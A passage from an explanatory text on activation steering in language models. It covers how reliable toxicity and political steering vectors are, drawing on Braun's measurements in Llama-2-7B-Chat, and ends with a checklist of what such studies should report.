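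A simpler warning sign is disagreement among the activation differences that are averaged to make the steering vector. Braun measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Where these cosines were higher, steering had larger effects and less often moved the model's answer the wrong way. In the earlier example, insults differ from civil text by (3, 0) and threats by (0, 2). The mean difference has a cosine of 0.83 with the insult difference but only 0.55 with the threat difference, so steering with it would probably be less reliable for threats.

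Steering was also more reliable where the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector. These results come from one model answering two-option questions, and Gao and colleagues cite a later study in which separation did not consistently predict success. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. Bundled effects would also make the differences point in different directions, so a low cosine between them indicates a problem but not its cause.

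Braun also found that seven ways of prompting the model gave different directions for the same behaviour, but these steered about equally well. Two toxicity vectors could therefore reduce abuse equally well and still have different overlaps with politics, which is the problem of non-unique subspaces again. For most behaviours, the vector from about 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. That is probably stable enough for steering, but not for measuring small overlaps. An estimate with a cosine of 0.95 to the true toxicity direction could have a cosine of up to 0.31 with a political direction that is perpendicular to the true one.

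### What to report

Readers can judge a measurement of how a model represents toxicity and politics only if its authors state:

- how they defined "toxic" and "political", who or what labelled the texts, and how many texts were in each combination of labels;
- which topics and sources they used to estimate the subspaces, train the probes and test them;
- the model version, layer, token position, estimator, number of directions, centring and inner product;
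- the overlap, with scores for unrelated concepts and for two estimates of the same concept;
- retention, leakage, purity and interference for both subspaces, with the accuracy from guessing and from the whole activation;
- the type and strength of each edit, its effect on its own concept, and the off-target shifts in both the probe readings and the text;
- how much those shifts varied between texts, and how often the model refused or gave an invalid answer;
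- which other layers, estimators and numbers of directions they tried, and whether the conclusion changed.
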